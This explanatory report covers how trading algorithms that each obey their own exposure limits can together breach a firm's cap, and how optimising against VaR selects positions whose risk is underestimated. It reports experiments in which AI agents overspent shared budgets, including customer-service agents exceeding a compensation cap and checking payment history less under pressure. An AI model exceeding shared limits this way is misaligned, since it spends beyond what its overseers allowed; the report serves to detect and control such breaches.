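# How trading algorithms exceed exposure limits while pursuing their own objectives, and the controls that detect it

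## What is an exposure limit, and what does a trading algorithm optimise?

A trading algorithm is a computer program that decides what to buy or sell in a financial market, when, at what price and in what quantity, without a person approving each order. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms run many of them at once. Exposure is the amount a firm stands to gain or lose when the market moves, and an exposure limit is a cap on that amount. A firm normally sets an overall limit for itself and smaller ones for each desk (a group of traders with a common strategy) and each algorithm. Each algorithm optimises its own objective, such as trading profit or a good price for a client, which usually doesn't include the firm's total exposure. So every algorithm can keep to its own limit while the firm exceeds the overall one. If a limit is based on an estimate of risk, an algorithm can also take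 on more risk than the limit is meant to allow, by finding positions whose risk the estimate understates.

### Measuring exposure

A long position, most simply shares the trader owns, gains when the price rises. A short position gains when the price falls, because the trader has sold borrowed shares and can buy them back for less. Suppose an algorithm is long 100,000 shares of one oil company and short 60,000 shares of another, both priced at $50. It has $5 million long and $3 million short.

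Gross exposure adds the two, giving $8 million. Net exposure subtracts one from the other, giving $2 million. If all oil shares rise by 1%, the book gains $20,000, in line with its net exposure. If the first company falls by 10% while the second rises by 10%, the book loses $800,000, and gross exposure is the better guide to the loss. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international rules on bank capital, distinguishes offsets from hedges. An offset nets long and short positions in the *same* risk factor. A hedge sets positions in correlated instruments against each other, which leaves basis risk, the risk that their prices diverge. A firm that nets one oil company against another is therefore treating a hedge as an offset.

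Derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the price of something else, need two more measures. Notional value is the number of underlying units times their current price, so an option on 100,000 shares at $50 has a notional value of $5 million, whatever the option cost. Sensitivity is the estimated change in value for a small move in one risk factor. If that option gains 40 cents per share for each dollar the share price rises, it behaves for the moment like 40,000 shares, or $2 million of stock. The same contract can count as $5 million toward a notional limit and $2 million toward a sensitivity limit.

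Value-at-risk (VaR) summarises a whole portfolio's risk as a single loss figure. A one-day 99% VaR of $100,000 means that the firm expects to lose more than $100,000 on about one trading day in a hundred. Losses can exceed VaR, though people often read it as a worst case. JPMorgan Chase's *Management's discussion and analysis* for 2025 reports losses beyond the bank's 95% VaR on 12 of 259 days, close to the 13 or so expected at a rate of five days in every hundred. Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on the days when losses exceed VaR. If the five worst days out of 500 cost $110,000, $120,000, $150,000, $220,000 and $400,000, the 99% ES is $200,000. Both VaR and ES are estimates, usually from past prices (JPMorgan Chase uses the previous 12 months), and any error in them affects limits based on them.

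### From the board to the algorithm

*Principles for An Effective Risk Appetite Framework* (2013), published by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, defines the terms used at the top of the hierarchy. Risk capacity is the most risk a firm could take before breaching constraints such as those on capital and liquidity. Risk appetite is the smaller amount it is willing to take, which its directors approve in writing. Risk limits divide that amount among business lines, legal entities and lower levels. For example, a firm that could survive a $20 million trading loss might be willing to risk losing $5 million. It might then cap its net holding of shares at $50 million, reasoning that a 10% fall in the market would cost it $5 million.

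*Cross-Asset Limit Allocation of Trading Desks* (Bräuning, Du and Stein, 2026) uses supervisory data on 1,114 desks at 16 banks from 2016 to 2023 to study how banks pass limits down to their desks. The bank gives capacity to its trading unit, the unit divides it among asset classes such as equities or government bonds, and each asset class divides its share among desks. This capacity is scarce. When competitors closed desks in one asset class, the remaining banks raised their own limits there by 15% and cut them in other classes by 14%, for a one-standard-deviation rise in the capacity that competitors had withdrawn. Limits did not change in 84% of desk-months, and a change needs a manager's approval.

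Limits can also apply to individual algorithms, one level below the desk. The Senior Supervisors Group's *Algorithmic Trading Briefing Note* (2015), written by staff of banking and securities supervisors from ten countries and the EU, advises firms to put position limits on an algorithm when they first deploy it. Mondaq's *Effective governance of algorithmic trading in wholesale markets* says it is good practice to document both the overall risk limits and the limits within each algorithm. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, expects someone to be responsible for keeping an accurate inventory of algorithms and risk controls.

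The limits at each level usually add up to more than the limit above them, mainly because the combined risk is usually smaller than the sum of the separate risks. In 2025 the average VaR of JPMorgan Chase's investment-bank trading was $35 million for fixed income, $9 million for foreign exchange, $17 million for equities and $24 million for commodities and other risks. Those sum to $85 million, but the VaR of the combined portfolio averaged $34 million. The bank reports the $51 million difference as a diversification benefit, which arises because the four categories rarely lose heavily on the same day.

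For two desks with VaRs of V₁ and V₂, and normally distributed returns with an average near zero, the combined figure is

√(V₁² + V₂² + 2ρV₁V₂)

where ρ is the correlation between the desks' profits. Two desks at $10 million each make $20 million if ρ is 1, about $14 million if it is 0, and nothing at all if it is −1. The trouble is that ρ depends on what the traders decide to do. Dresel, Härtl and Johanning, in *Risk Capital Allocation using Value at Risk Limits*, point out that if two traders each deal in one stock, the correlation between their results is the correlation between the stocks when both are on the same side of the market, and *minus* that number when they are on opposite sides. Nobody setting limits months in advance can know which it will be.

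Dresel and colleagues describe two ways banks have dealt with this. Some ignore correlation and make the sub-limits sum to the total, which leaves a reserve for days of heavy losses. Others let the sub-limits sum to more than the total, but even then much of the limit can go unused. In their simulation, thirty traders, each dealing in one German stock, share a VaR limit of €3 million. The sub-limits allow for imperfect correlation between the stocks but assume that all thirty traders might go long together, so no combination of trades can breach the total. Even the smallest sub-limit is €108,391, so together they exceed €3 million. The traders always use their own limits in full, but the division uses only 31.38% of its limit on average because some traders are long while others are short. A bank that wants to use more of its limit therefore has a commercial motive to set larger sub-limits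 and rely on traders continuing to take opposing positions.

There is also some evidence that human traders leave room below their limits. The median desk in the data of Bräuning and colleagues uses about a quarter of its VaR limit, although usage exceeds two-thirds in more than 5% of desk-months. *Risk-averse Dealers in a Risk-free Market*, a Federal Reserve working paper on US Treasury desks, finds that dealers become more inclined to cut their positions as they approach the limit, and require more compensation to take on further risk. People behave this way when a breach would have bad consequences for them. An algorithm slows down near its limit only if its design or training makes it do so. Otherwise it keeps trading as usual until it reaches the limit and its orders start to fail.

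### Ten algorithms under one limit

The firm with the $50 million cap runs ten algorithms, all trading US shares that tend to move together, and allows each of them up to $10 million net, long or short. An automatic check compares each algorithm's position only with its own $10 million limit.

The ten local limits sum to $100 million, twice the aggregate limit. This seems reasonable at first. If each algorithm used a quarter of its limit, as the median bank desk does, the firm would hold only $25 million even with all ten on the same side. If all ten were full but five were long and five short, its net exposure would be zero, though its gross exposure would be $100 million, which a net limit doesn't restrict. To rule out a breach by arithmetic alone, the firm would have to cut each local limit to $5 million, and most of that capacity would go unused on most days. So it keeps the larger limits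 and relies on the algorithms not filling them in the same direction at the same time. How safe that is depends partly on what the algorithms optimise.

### What each kind of algorithm maximises

A *market maker* continuously offers to buy at one price and to sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. When it buys more than it sells, it accumulates an inventory of shares that may lose value before it can sell them. *Market Informedness and Market-Maker Profitability* (2026), following Avellaneda and Stoikov's 2008 model, gives the usual objective as final wealth minus a penalty for inventory risk. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty at each step is γ|Q|, where Q is the inventory and γ sets the penalty's weight. A positive γ makes profits steadier but lower on average.

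This is the closest that any of the common objectives comes to including exposure. Q is only the market maker's own inventory, so the penalty does not depend on the firm's total exposure. If one of the ten algorithms is long $5 million, its penalty is the same whether the other nine are short and the firm is nearly flat, or the other nine are also long and the firm is at its cap.

An *execution* algorithm minimises the cost of trading by splitting a large instruction, the parent order, into many small child orders. *A Distributed Method for Cooperative Transaction Cost Mitigation* (Devanathan, Bell and colleagues, 2026) uses a common model of that cost, which adds half the gap between buying and selling prices to a price-impact term that grows with the size of the trade to the power 3/2. Doubling an order therefore multiplies its impact cost by about 2.8, which is why the algorithm splits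 it. The objective does not include exposure. Somebody else decided on the position, and an algorithm instructed to buy $8 million of shares succeeds if it buys the full amount at a low trading cost.

*Arbitrage* strategies buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it, or something closely related, where it is expensive. They maximise the price gap they capture, minus costs. Their net exposure is close to zero by design, but their gross exposure can be very large, so a net limit of $10 million barely constrains them unless only one half of a trade goes through.

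Strategies of any of these types can also be *learned*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more of it. It ends up maximising whatever its designers wrote into the reward and the training procedure. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026), the agent's reward is its realised profit. Adding a training penalty for high inventory and low cash raised that reward, perhaps because the agent kept cash free for later trades and avoided stock that was hard to sell. This contrasts with the trade-off in the γ|Q| experiments, so a penalty's effect on profit seems to depend on the set-up. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) subtracts from the reward the cost of hedging and a penalty that adapts to the agent's available cash and the value of its inventory. It also uses a threshold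 on how much the agent may hold. In all of these designs, the inventory is again the agent's own.

The firm's total does appear in one place. Devanathan and colleagues model a firm whose portfolio managers each choose trades xᵢ to minimise a private objective fᵢ, which already includes that manager's own risk limits. The firm's problem is to

minimise Σ λᵢfᵢ(xᵢ) + γφ(z), subject to z = Σ λᵢxᵢ and z ∈ *Z*

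Here λᵢ is manager *i*'s share of the firm's assets, z is the firm's net trade, φ is the cost of executing it, γ now scales that cost, and *Z* is the set of net trades the firm allows. Caps on net exposure to an asset class, on leverage and on turnover are all included in *Z*. Without φ and *Z*, the problem splits into separate problems that each manager can solve without knowing about the others. In the running example, the ten $10 million limits are in the ten fᵢ and the $50 million limit is in *Z*. If nobody solves the joint problem, the algorithms' own calculations don't include the $50 million limit.

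The paper is mathematical and does not describe any actual firm. It also shows that some managers can do worse by cooperating than by acting alone, which is relevant to firms that pay people, or train programs, on their individual results.

### Three ways past a limit

A limit is circumvented when exposure grows beyond what the limit was meant to allow but still passes the checks in force, whether or not anyone intended it.

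Exposures can add up across algorithms. If six of the ten algorithms each go long by $9 million, every check passes, but the firm holds a $54 million long position. The Senior Supervisors Group warned of a similar problem, an "unintended accumulation of a large position" during the day, before end-of-day risk processes take effect. The records are all accurate, so the firm could detect the problem by adding them up in time.

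An optimiser can also exploit a flaw in the risk measure. Suppose the firm replaces the dollar limits with VaR limits, and a profit-seeking algorithm gradually shifts into positions whose losses are too rare to affect VaR. The records are again accurate, but adding them up doesn't reveal the risk because the VaR figures understate it.

The remaining case is rogue trading, in which a person deliberately misleads the firm with false records, for example by booking fictitious hedges or hiding losses in a forgotten account. Devanathan and colleagues mention a mild version, in which a manager multiplies the stated objective by 1,000 to get priority in the joint problem, but they assume it doesn't happen. The line between this case and the second isn't always clear, since a trader who deliberately takes risks the VaR model misses may never file a false record. But rogue trading is mostly a problem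 of fraud. It is relevant to algorithms chiefly because some of its controls, such as checking positions against the counterparty's records, work regardless of how the position arose.

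## How can algorithms that each obey their own limit breach the total?

The ten algorithms in the running example can take the firm past its $50 million cap while each stays within its own $10 million limit. This can happen when they all respond to the same signal, when their results become more closely correlated, when two of them use the same spare capacity at the same moment, or when they hold one risk in several instruments that the firm counts under different limits. The numbers below are illustrative. The evidence comes from mathematics, simulation and experiments in which software agents spent shared budgets, not from trading in live markets.

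### One signal, ten buyers

Suppose the firm starts the day with no positions and an inflation figure comes out lower than expected. Different teams built the ten algorithms, but all ten use a forecast that rises on such news, and each starts buying US shares in child orders of $1 million. The only check on each order is whether it would keep that algorithm within its $10 million limit. After each algorithm has placed five orders, the firm is long $50 million and at its cap, so the 51st order breaches it. The checks pass that order and the 49 after it, leaving the firm long $100 million. A 10% fall in the market would then cost it $10 million, twice what its directors had agreed to risk.

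The algorithm that sent the 51st order did nothing that the other nine didn't do. In *Compositional Policy Violations*, Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) call this a *cumulative sum violation*, in which individually compliant actions together breach a rule because no check applies to their sum. In their example, an AI purchasing agent may spend up to $100 at a time without approval, and up to $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90, each of which passes the check on single purchases, but the day's total is $270. Kurady and colleagues build the category from worked examples and don't measure how often such violations occur.

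The algorithms can breach the total without communicating. In *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026) call it "shared-environment coupling" when agents concentrate an outcome just by reacting to common signals. In a purchasing example from *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), one price alert leads fifty agents to overdraw a shared tolerance by a factor of 2.4.

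A strong signal undermines both assumptions behind the larger local limits, that the algorithms will use only part of their limits and that some will hold opposing positions. When the signal puts all ten on the same side, the total stays under $50 million only if they use less than half of their limits on average. But algorithms usually take larger positions when a forecast is strong.

### Correlation that rises after the limits are set

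Risk can also grow while every position stays the same size. Take volatility, the standard deviation of daily profit and loss, as the measure. If n strategies each have volatility s, and the correlation between the results of any two is r, the variance of the total has n terms of s² for the strategies themselves and n(n−1) terms of rs² for the pairs. The square root of the sum is the firm's total volatility:

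s√(n + n(n−1)r)

For ten strategies with a volatility of $1 million each, this gives the figures below. The last column shows the 99% VaR, which is 2.33 times the volatility, assuming normally distributed results with an average of zero.

| Correlation between strategies | Total volatility | 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $3.16 million | $7.4 million |
| 0.1 | $4.36 million | $10.2 million |
| 0.3 | $6.08 million | $14.2 million |
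| 0.5 | $7.42 million | $17.3 million |
| 0.8 | $9.06 million | $21.1 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $23.3 million |

Suppose the firm caps total volatility at $5 million and gives each strategy a limit of $1 million, having estimated the correlation r at 0.1. Total volatility is then $4.36 million, which leaves little room for r to rise. The total reaches $5 million when 10 + 90r equals 25, at a correlation of 0.17. If r rises to 0.8, total volatility is more than twice the original $4.36 million, even though each strategy's volatility is still $1 million.

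Running more, smaller strategies helps only while correlation is low. If twenty strategies, each with a volatility of $500,000, replace the ten, the total falls from $4.36 million to $3.81 million at r = 0.1, but only from $9.06 million to $9 million at r = 0.8. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical analysis of AI trading agents built on one model. The shared model is a common factor in their behaviour, so adding agents that use it brings no diversification.

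High correlation also makes positions more expensive to exit, because all the strategies sell at once. *Liquidity-Based Audit of AI and Algorithmic Trading Strategies* (Aldridge, 2026) models N correlated strategies that together demand more liquidity (willing counterparties at the current price) than the rest of the market supplies. Prices then have to move until buyers and sellers match, and the resulting welfare loss grows with N², so doubling the number of strategies quadruples the loss. The theorem covers a whole market rather than one firm's accounts, but it suggests that a volatility figure calculated from ordinary days will understate what the firm loses if it has to cut all ten positions together.

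### Two orders against one reading

A firm that does check the total can still exceed it if the total is out of date. Say the firm has used $46 million of its $50 million, and two algorithms each want to buy another $3 million:

1. Algorithm A reads $46 million, calculates that its order would bring the total to $49 million, and passes the check.
2. Before A's order shows up in the total, algorithm B also reads $46 million, makes the same calculation and passes.
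3. Both orders trade, and the firm holds $52 million.

If B had waited for A, it would have read $49 million and the check would have rejected its order. Programmers call this dependence on timing a race condition. Both calculations are correct, and a test that runs one algorithm at a time will never reveal the fault.

The record can also end up wrong. If each algorithm writes back the total it calculated, the second entry replaces the first and the system shows $49 million. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes the same error with a budget that has one unit left. Two disconnected copies of the record both show one unit, and an agent spends it at each copy. Once the copies are synchronized, both show a balance of zero. Because zero is a valid balance, nobody looking at that record alone would suspect that the agents had spent two units.

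Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced the race with three AI agents that drew on a shared budget of 60 units to call a language model. Each agent's program checked the unspent balance, made the call, and then recorded the amount used. While the first agent waited for its reply, the other two checked the same unspent balance. Each call used 23 units, so the agents used 69 in total and exceeded the budget in all 30 trials. When the program locked the balance and reserved an estimated amount before each call, none of 30 trials exceeded the budget. The model's settings made the trials nearly identical, so they show how the race happens but give little evidence of how often. Khan also found the race in 11 entries of a catalogue of budget problems reported by users and developers of AI agent software, so at least some code written in practice has this flaw.

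A missing reply from the exchange can also cause a breach. Suppose the firm sets aside $3 million of capacity for an order, hears nothing from the exchange, and after a few seconds releases the capacity to another algorithm. If the exchange never received the order, this is safe. If the exchange filled the order and the confirmation is late, the firm has used the same $3 million twice. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation* points out that the firm can't tell the two cases apart when it decides, and that waiting longer doesn't remove the ambiguity.

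The total can also change without a new order. If the firm holds $48 million of shares and prices rise by 5%, it holds $50.4 million. Kurady and colleagues use the term *threshold laundering* for cases where a check applies the limit correctly but a later step takes the quantity past it. In their insurance example, a company must refer any customer with more than $250,000 of past losses to a manager. A customer with $210,000 of losses passes the check, then a document with another $75,000 claim arrives and nobody checks again. In a cumulative sum violation, by contrast, there is no check on the total. They put race conditions outside both categories, because both kinds of violation occur even when every step runs strictly in order.

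### One risk under three limits

Now suppose the firm's totals are accurate and current, but it keeps a separate total for each type of instrument. One algorithm buys $20 million of stock-index futures, contracts to buy at a fixed price on a later date. Another sells put options, which oblige it to buy shares at a fixed price if the holder chooses to sell. For small market moves, these options gain and lose like $20 million of shares. A third algorithm buys $20 million of a fund that tracks the same index. The firm allows $25 million each for futures, options and funds, and applies the $50 million cap only to shares it holds directly.

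Every limit has room left, and the total for directly held shares is zero, yet the firm has $60 million of exposure to one index. If the index fell 10%, the firm would lose about $2 million on the futures, $2 million on the fund and somewhat more than $2 million on the options, because a sold put's exposure grows as the market falls.

Adding the three together helps only if the firm first converts them to a common unit. If the options enter the total at the price the algorithm received for them, say $1 million, the sum is $41 million and the firm appears to be well within its cap. The same problem arises with notional value and sensitivity, but here the choice of unit determines whether anyone notices the breach.

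Kurady and colleagues list a related limitation of their proposed detector. To add up an entity's activity, the detector has to know which events belong to that entity, and aliases or multiple accounts can split the total. More complete records don't correct a sum taken over the wrong group. The classification problem is hard to see because each entry and subtotal in the firm's records is correct.

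### Why separate checks cannot protect a shared budget

Heng (2026) describes the general problem in *Global Coherence*, a study of teams of AI agents. Two or more agents share a budget B of at least 1. Their combined spending must not exceed B, but each agent tracks only its own spending and cannot see the total. Heng's Proposition 3.3 states that two agents can then start from the same point, each spend an amount that its own check allows, and together take the total past B.

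One example is enough for the proof. Two agents share a budget of B, and neither has spent anything. The rule allows either agent to spend the whole budget if the other spends nothing. Each agent's check ignores the other's spending, so both checks still pass if both agents spend B, which brings the total to 2B. The total can exceed the budget even if neither agent spends all of it. With a budget of 10, two agents can each spend 6 and reach 12.

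The underlying idea comes from database research. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) developed *invariant confluence*, a test of whether changes that separately preserve a rule also preserve it when combined. They proved that separate copies of a database can process a set of transactions without waiting for each other if, and only if, the transactions pass this test. *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (2020) illustrates the test with a bank account whose balance must not go below zero. Two deposits pass, but two withdrawals fail because the account may be able to cover either one but not both. Purchases under a cap fail for the same reason, since each may fit under the cap when the two together would exceed it.

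This result shows that the ten algorithms could breach the cap, but not how likely they are to do so. It also assumes that each agent may use up to the full common budget. With local limits of $10 million, it takes at least six algorithms to breach the cap, rather than two. A breach is still possible because the ten limits add up to more than the cap. A firm that allows this is relying on something other than separate checks to keep the total under the cap.

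Trading positions also differ from Heng's budget because they can go down when an algorithm sells. This makes a breach less likely on an average day but doesn't affect the proof, which needs only one combination that breaches the total, such as several algorithms buying at once.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues prove a similar but looser result, that a system can violate a collective rule even when every component passes its local check on every decision. In their counterexample, two groups of loan applicants are equally creditworthy, but the lender has thinner records for one group and so estimates its creditworthiness less precisely. Each scoring program subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and approves applicants above a threshold. The programs always pass the local check, which requires equal decisions for applicants with equal scores, but they approve fewer people from the group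 with thinner records.

In the accompanying simulation of 200 scoring programs, the gap in approval rates grew from 0.05 to 0.41 without any local check failing. The size of that increase is weak evidence, because the simulation's rules made the programs steadily more averse to uncertainty. The lending case is also closer to that of the firm whose limit on directly held shares doesn't cover its futures than to the shared-budget problem. One scoring program could produce the disparity on its own, because the local check tests for something other than the collective rule.

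### Agents that could see the total

Algorithms can breach a shared limit even when each can see the running total. Heng tested this with teams of three AI agents that planned, carried out and verified a software task under a shared limit of 20 commands. Teams without a live count exceeded the limit in all five runs, issuing between 57 and 72 commands. Teams that could see the count issued far fewer, with a median of 29 against 70, but still exceeded the limit in four of five runs. The breaches stopped only when the software refused the 21st command.

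In an earlier attempt in the same study, Heng installed a guard on the budget, but it made no difference to the results. The guard counted entries in an internal ledger instead of commands, and the agents issued between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. A firm might make the same mistake by enforcing a limit on futures while its exposure builds up in options.

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, found the same weakness in a simulated customer-service department. Agents in five roles, such as billing and customer retention, dealt with one customer in turn. Each could pay compensation up to its own approval limit, and the department had a shared cap of $40. The agents could look up the policy and earlier payments to the customer, but their combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, including at least one run with each of the ten language models tested. When put under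 more pressure to perform, the agents paid out more and checked the payment history less often.

These experiments are small, and language-model agents differ from most trading algorithms in that they can read a number and then fail to act on it, whereas a conventional program that includes a check will run it every time. The results apply most directly to firms that leave the aggregate limit to an agent's judgement. The effect of performance pressure may be more general, because many algorithms could face a similar pressure if their objective rewards their own profit and gives no weight to the firm's remaining capacity.

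### When strategies offset each other

A risk manager could reply that the firm set generous local limits because the ten algorithms will rarely all be on the same side. This is a good argument, given the unused capacity in the simulation by Dresel and colleagues. Offsetting positions also save money. Devanathan and colleagues note that a firm that nets positions across its portfolio managers pays to borrow shares only for the net short position. If one manager is short $8 million of a company's shares and another is long $6 million of the same shares, the firm needs to borrow only $2 million worth. While both positions last, the price risk on $6 million cancels exactly.

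Strategies that are merely independent offer much weaker protection. Suppose each of the ten algorithms is at its full $10 million and is equally likely to be long or short. The firm's net exposure averages zero, but it exceeds $50 million whenever eight or more algorithms are on the same side. That happens in 112 of the 1,024 combinations, or about 11% of the time. If a shared signal raises each algorithm's chance of being long to 70%, with their choices otherwise independent, the probability of a breach rises to 38%. If the signal raises that chance to 90%, the probability of a breach is 93%.

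Ten strategies also cannot all be perfect opposites of each other. Two can be, but a third that is the opposite of one must match the other. By the volatility formula, the lowest common correlation that ten equally volatile strategies can have is −1/9, or about −0.11, at which their combined volatility is zero. At +0.1, it is $4.36 million. A rise of about 0.2 in the correlation, which the firm can only estimate, can therefore take the firm from perfectly hedged to close to its $5 million volatility limit.

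Hedges between different shares can fail when the correlation between those shares falls, which is the opposite of what the earlier table suggests. Suppose five algorithms are long $50 million of one group of technology shares and five are short $50 million of another, and each position has a daily volatility of $1 million. If the correlation between the two groups is 0.95, gains on one side nearly cancel losses on the other, and the combined volatility is about $316,000. If the correlation drops to 0.5, gains and losses cancel less, and the combined volatility rises to $1 million, even though the firm's net exposure in dollars is still zero.

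A firm can also lose offsetting positions when an algorithm reduces its own risk. Suppose seven algorithms are each long $10 million and three are each short $10 million, so the firm is $40 million net long and within its cap. Two of the short algorithms then reach their profit targets and buy back their shares. Each algorithm's exposure falls from $10 million to zero, which no local limit would prevent. The firm's gross exposure falls from $100 million to $80 million, but its net exposure rises to $60 million.

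## How does optimising against a risk measure weaken the limit built on it?

Suppose the firm now gives each of its ten algorithms a VaR limit instead of a dollar limit. An algorithm that seeks the most profit under this limit will tend to pick positions whose VaR the firm has underestimated, whether or not anyone intended it to. The evidence comes from mathematical models and calculations on simulated or past prices, not from observing algorithms as they trade.

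### Selecting the lowest estimate

An algorithm under such a limit solves the problem

maximise μ(x) subject to ρ̂(x) ≤ L

where x is the portfolio, μ(x) is its expected profit, ρ̂(x) is its estimated risk and L is the limit. The true risk, ρ(x), appears nowhere in the problem.

If profit and risk both double when a position doubles, the algorithm expands its chosen portfolio until the estimated risk equals the limit L. Its expected profit is then L × μ/ρ̂ and its true risk is L × ρ/ρ̂. To maximise profit, it picks the portfolio with the highest μ/ρ̂. That ratio can be high because the portfolio is profitable for its true risk or because ρ̂ is too low, and the algorithm can't distinguish the two.

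In a simple example, an algorithm chooses among 100 portfolios, each with the same expected profit and a true risk of 1. The firm estimates each portfolio's risk with a standard error of 10%, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. Most of the estimates fall between 0.8 and 1.2, but the lowest will be about 0.75 on average. The algorithm picks the portfolio with that estimate because, under a limit of 1, it can scale that position up the most, by a factor of 1/0.75. It then carries about 1.33 times the permitted risk, while the firm's report shows exactly 1. A portfolio picked at random and scaled in the same way would exceed the limit by only about 1% on average.

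The excess grows with the number of portfolios the algorithm can choose from:

| Portfolios to choose from | Average lowest estimate | True risk at a limit of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 1.48 |
| 10,000 | 0.61 | 1.63 |

An automated search can cover far more than 10,000 portfolios, although many will be near-copies with similar errors, which add little to the effect. More data reduces the effect. Estimating volatility from 50 daily returns gives a standard error of roughly 10%. With 250 returns, the standard error is about 4.5%, and the excess for 100 portfolios drops from 33% to about 13%.

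MacRae and Watkins, in *A Disaster Waiting to Happen*, compare this selection bias to a golf tournament. The winner is probably good but probably also lucky, so the winning score is a poor forecast of that player's next round. They measured the bias by simulating assets with equal volatility and no correlation, then searching for the portfolio with the lowest estimated volatility. With ten observations per asset, the estimate was about 30% too low. With two per asset, the true volatility was probably 2.5 to 3.5 times the estimate. Random-matrix theory gives similar figures. For N assets and T observations, both large, the lowest estimate is about 1 − √(N/T) times the true volatility, which is 0.68 with ten observations per asset and 0.29 with two.

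They also tested real prices, using five years of monthly returns on 50 currencies. The portfolio with the lowest estimated volatility, 0.26%, had a volatility of 7.43% in a later period, nearly 29 times as high. The portfolio with the highest estimate, 51%, had a later volatility of 52%. The same data gave a useless estimate for the first portfolio and a good one for the second, and an optimiser under a risk limit can gain by finding portfolios like the first, whose risk is underestimated. This is close to a worst case, since there were only 60 observations for 50 currencies and the search minimised estimated risk without regard to profit.

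### Errors that traders know about, or share

A trader can also exploit the errors deliberately. Ju and Pearson (1998) note in *Using Value-at-Risk to Control Risk Taking* that VaR estimates rely on past data, so a trader often knows where they are wrong. If a currency has been calm for a year and its central bank is about to reconsider a fixed exchange rate, last year's prices will understate the risk. A trader with a VaR limit can then take a larger position in that currency than the limit was meant to allow.

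Ju and Pearson found that VaR estimates were too low on average under all three assumptions they considered about the trader's motives and behaviour, and in some circumstances far too low. The trader doesn't have to know about the errors. Ju and Pearson point out that bias also arises when a trader uses the estimated covariance matrix, the table of estimated variances and correlations, to pursue some portfolio objective. This is the more natural case for an algorithm. If the firm calculates VaR from the same matrix that the algorithm uses to size its positions, every error that leads the algorithm to take a larger position also makes VaR understate that position's risk.

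Humphreys's *How to spot a VaR cheat* describes how energy traders can use weaknesses in VaR to appear to be taking no risk. *Why risk is so hard to measure* (Danielsson and Zhou, 2017) concludes that firms can easily understate VaR on purpose without violating regulations. A firm can also change its VaR model, as JPMorgan Chase did in 2012, the year of its $6.2 billion trading loss.

Errors in risk estimates do the most damage when many traders share them. MacRae and Watkins point out that if the risk system underestimates the risk of one trade, all the firm's traders will tend to take it on, and the same risk will build up in books that look separate. In the running example, suppose each algorithm has a VaR limit of $100,000 and the system's estimate for one trade is a quarter too low. If all ten algorithms fill their limits with that trade, each has a true VaR of $133,000. Because they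 hold the same trade, there is no diversification benefit, and the firm's VaR is $1.33 million. The risk model has acted as a common signal, as the inflation figure did when it led all ten algorithms to buy at once.

When many investors rely on the same risk estimates, they can make those estimates wrong. Gresham College's *The folly of value at risk* describes investors who all buy assets with low past volatility and correlation. When one asset falls sharply, they exceed their risk budgets and sell several of these assets together, which makes the assets volatile and correlated.

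MacRae and Watkins propose a minimum for estimated volatility. The firm breaks its covariance matrix down into uncorrelated portfolios, raises any implausibly low volatility to a chosen floor, and puts the matrix back together. For the currencies, they reasoned that a typical volatility of 10% spread over four independent blocs gives 10%/√4, or 5%. With that floor, the later volatility of 7.43% is only about 1.5 times the estimate. However, the floor makes a portfolio with a really effective hedge look riskier than it is, so the firm may use less capacity than it could. They also advise firms never to state a trader's limit purely in terms of VaR estimated from past prices.

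### Two bonds that each have a VaR of zero

VaR can be misleading even when every probability is right, because it ignores the size of losses beyond its cut-off. If two bonds from unrelated companies each have a 4% chance of losing $100 and otherwise lose nothing, each has a 95% VaR of zero, because its chance of a loss is below 5%.

If one portfolio holds both bonds, the chance of at least one default is 1 − 0.96², or 7.84%, which is above 5%. The chance of two defaults is 0.16%. The portfolio's 95% VaR is therefore $100, although each bond on its own has a VaR of zero.

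Expected shortfall handles this better because it averages over the whole of the worst 5%. For one bond, default takes up four of those five percentage points:

(4% × $100 + 1% × $0) / 5% = $80

For both bonds, the worst 5% consists of the 0.16% chance of losing $200 and 4.84 percentage points in which the loss is $100:

(0.16% × $200 + 4.84% × $100) / 5% = $103.20

This is less than the $160 sum of the two separate figures, so ES shows a benefit from diversification where VaR shows a penalty.

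*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a risk measure should have, and calls a measure coherent if it has all four. *Subadditivity* means that the risk of a combined portfolio is never greater than the sum of its parts' risks. *Positive homogeneity* means that doubling a position doubles its risk. The other two are that a portfolio which always does at least as well as another has no more risk, and that adding cash reduces risk by the amount added. ES is coherent, but VaR is not, because it can violate subadditivity. VaR is subadditive at the usual confidence levels if returns are normally distributed, and violations appear mainly with rare, large losses such as defaults.

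This failure matters when a firm divides a limit among algorithms. Making the ten local limits sum to the aggregate limit would rule out a breach if the limits were in dollars, but it doesn't if they are in VaR. If each algorithm holds one such bond, each from a different, unrelated company, all ten have a VaR of zero. But the chance of two or more defaults is 5.8%, so the firm's 95% VaR is $200. *Coherent Measures of Risk*, a talk by Heath, who co-wrote the 1999 paper, criticises VaR for not allowing a firm to allocate risk limits among its activities.

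Heath also says that VaR can discourage diversification. A VaR limit of $50 would prevent an algorithm from holding one bond from each of the two companies, but allow it to hold 1,000 bonds from one of them. The larger position has a 4% chance of losing $100,000, but its VaR is still zero. If each bond pays even slightly more than its expected loss, an algorithm that maximises expected profit will buy as many as it can.

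### Larger losses for a cautious investor

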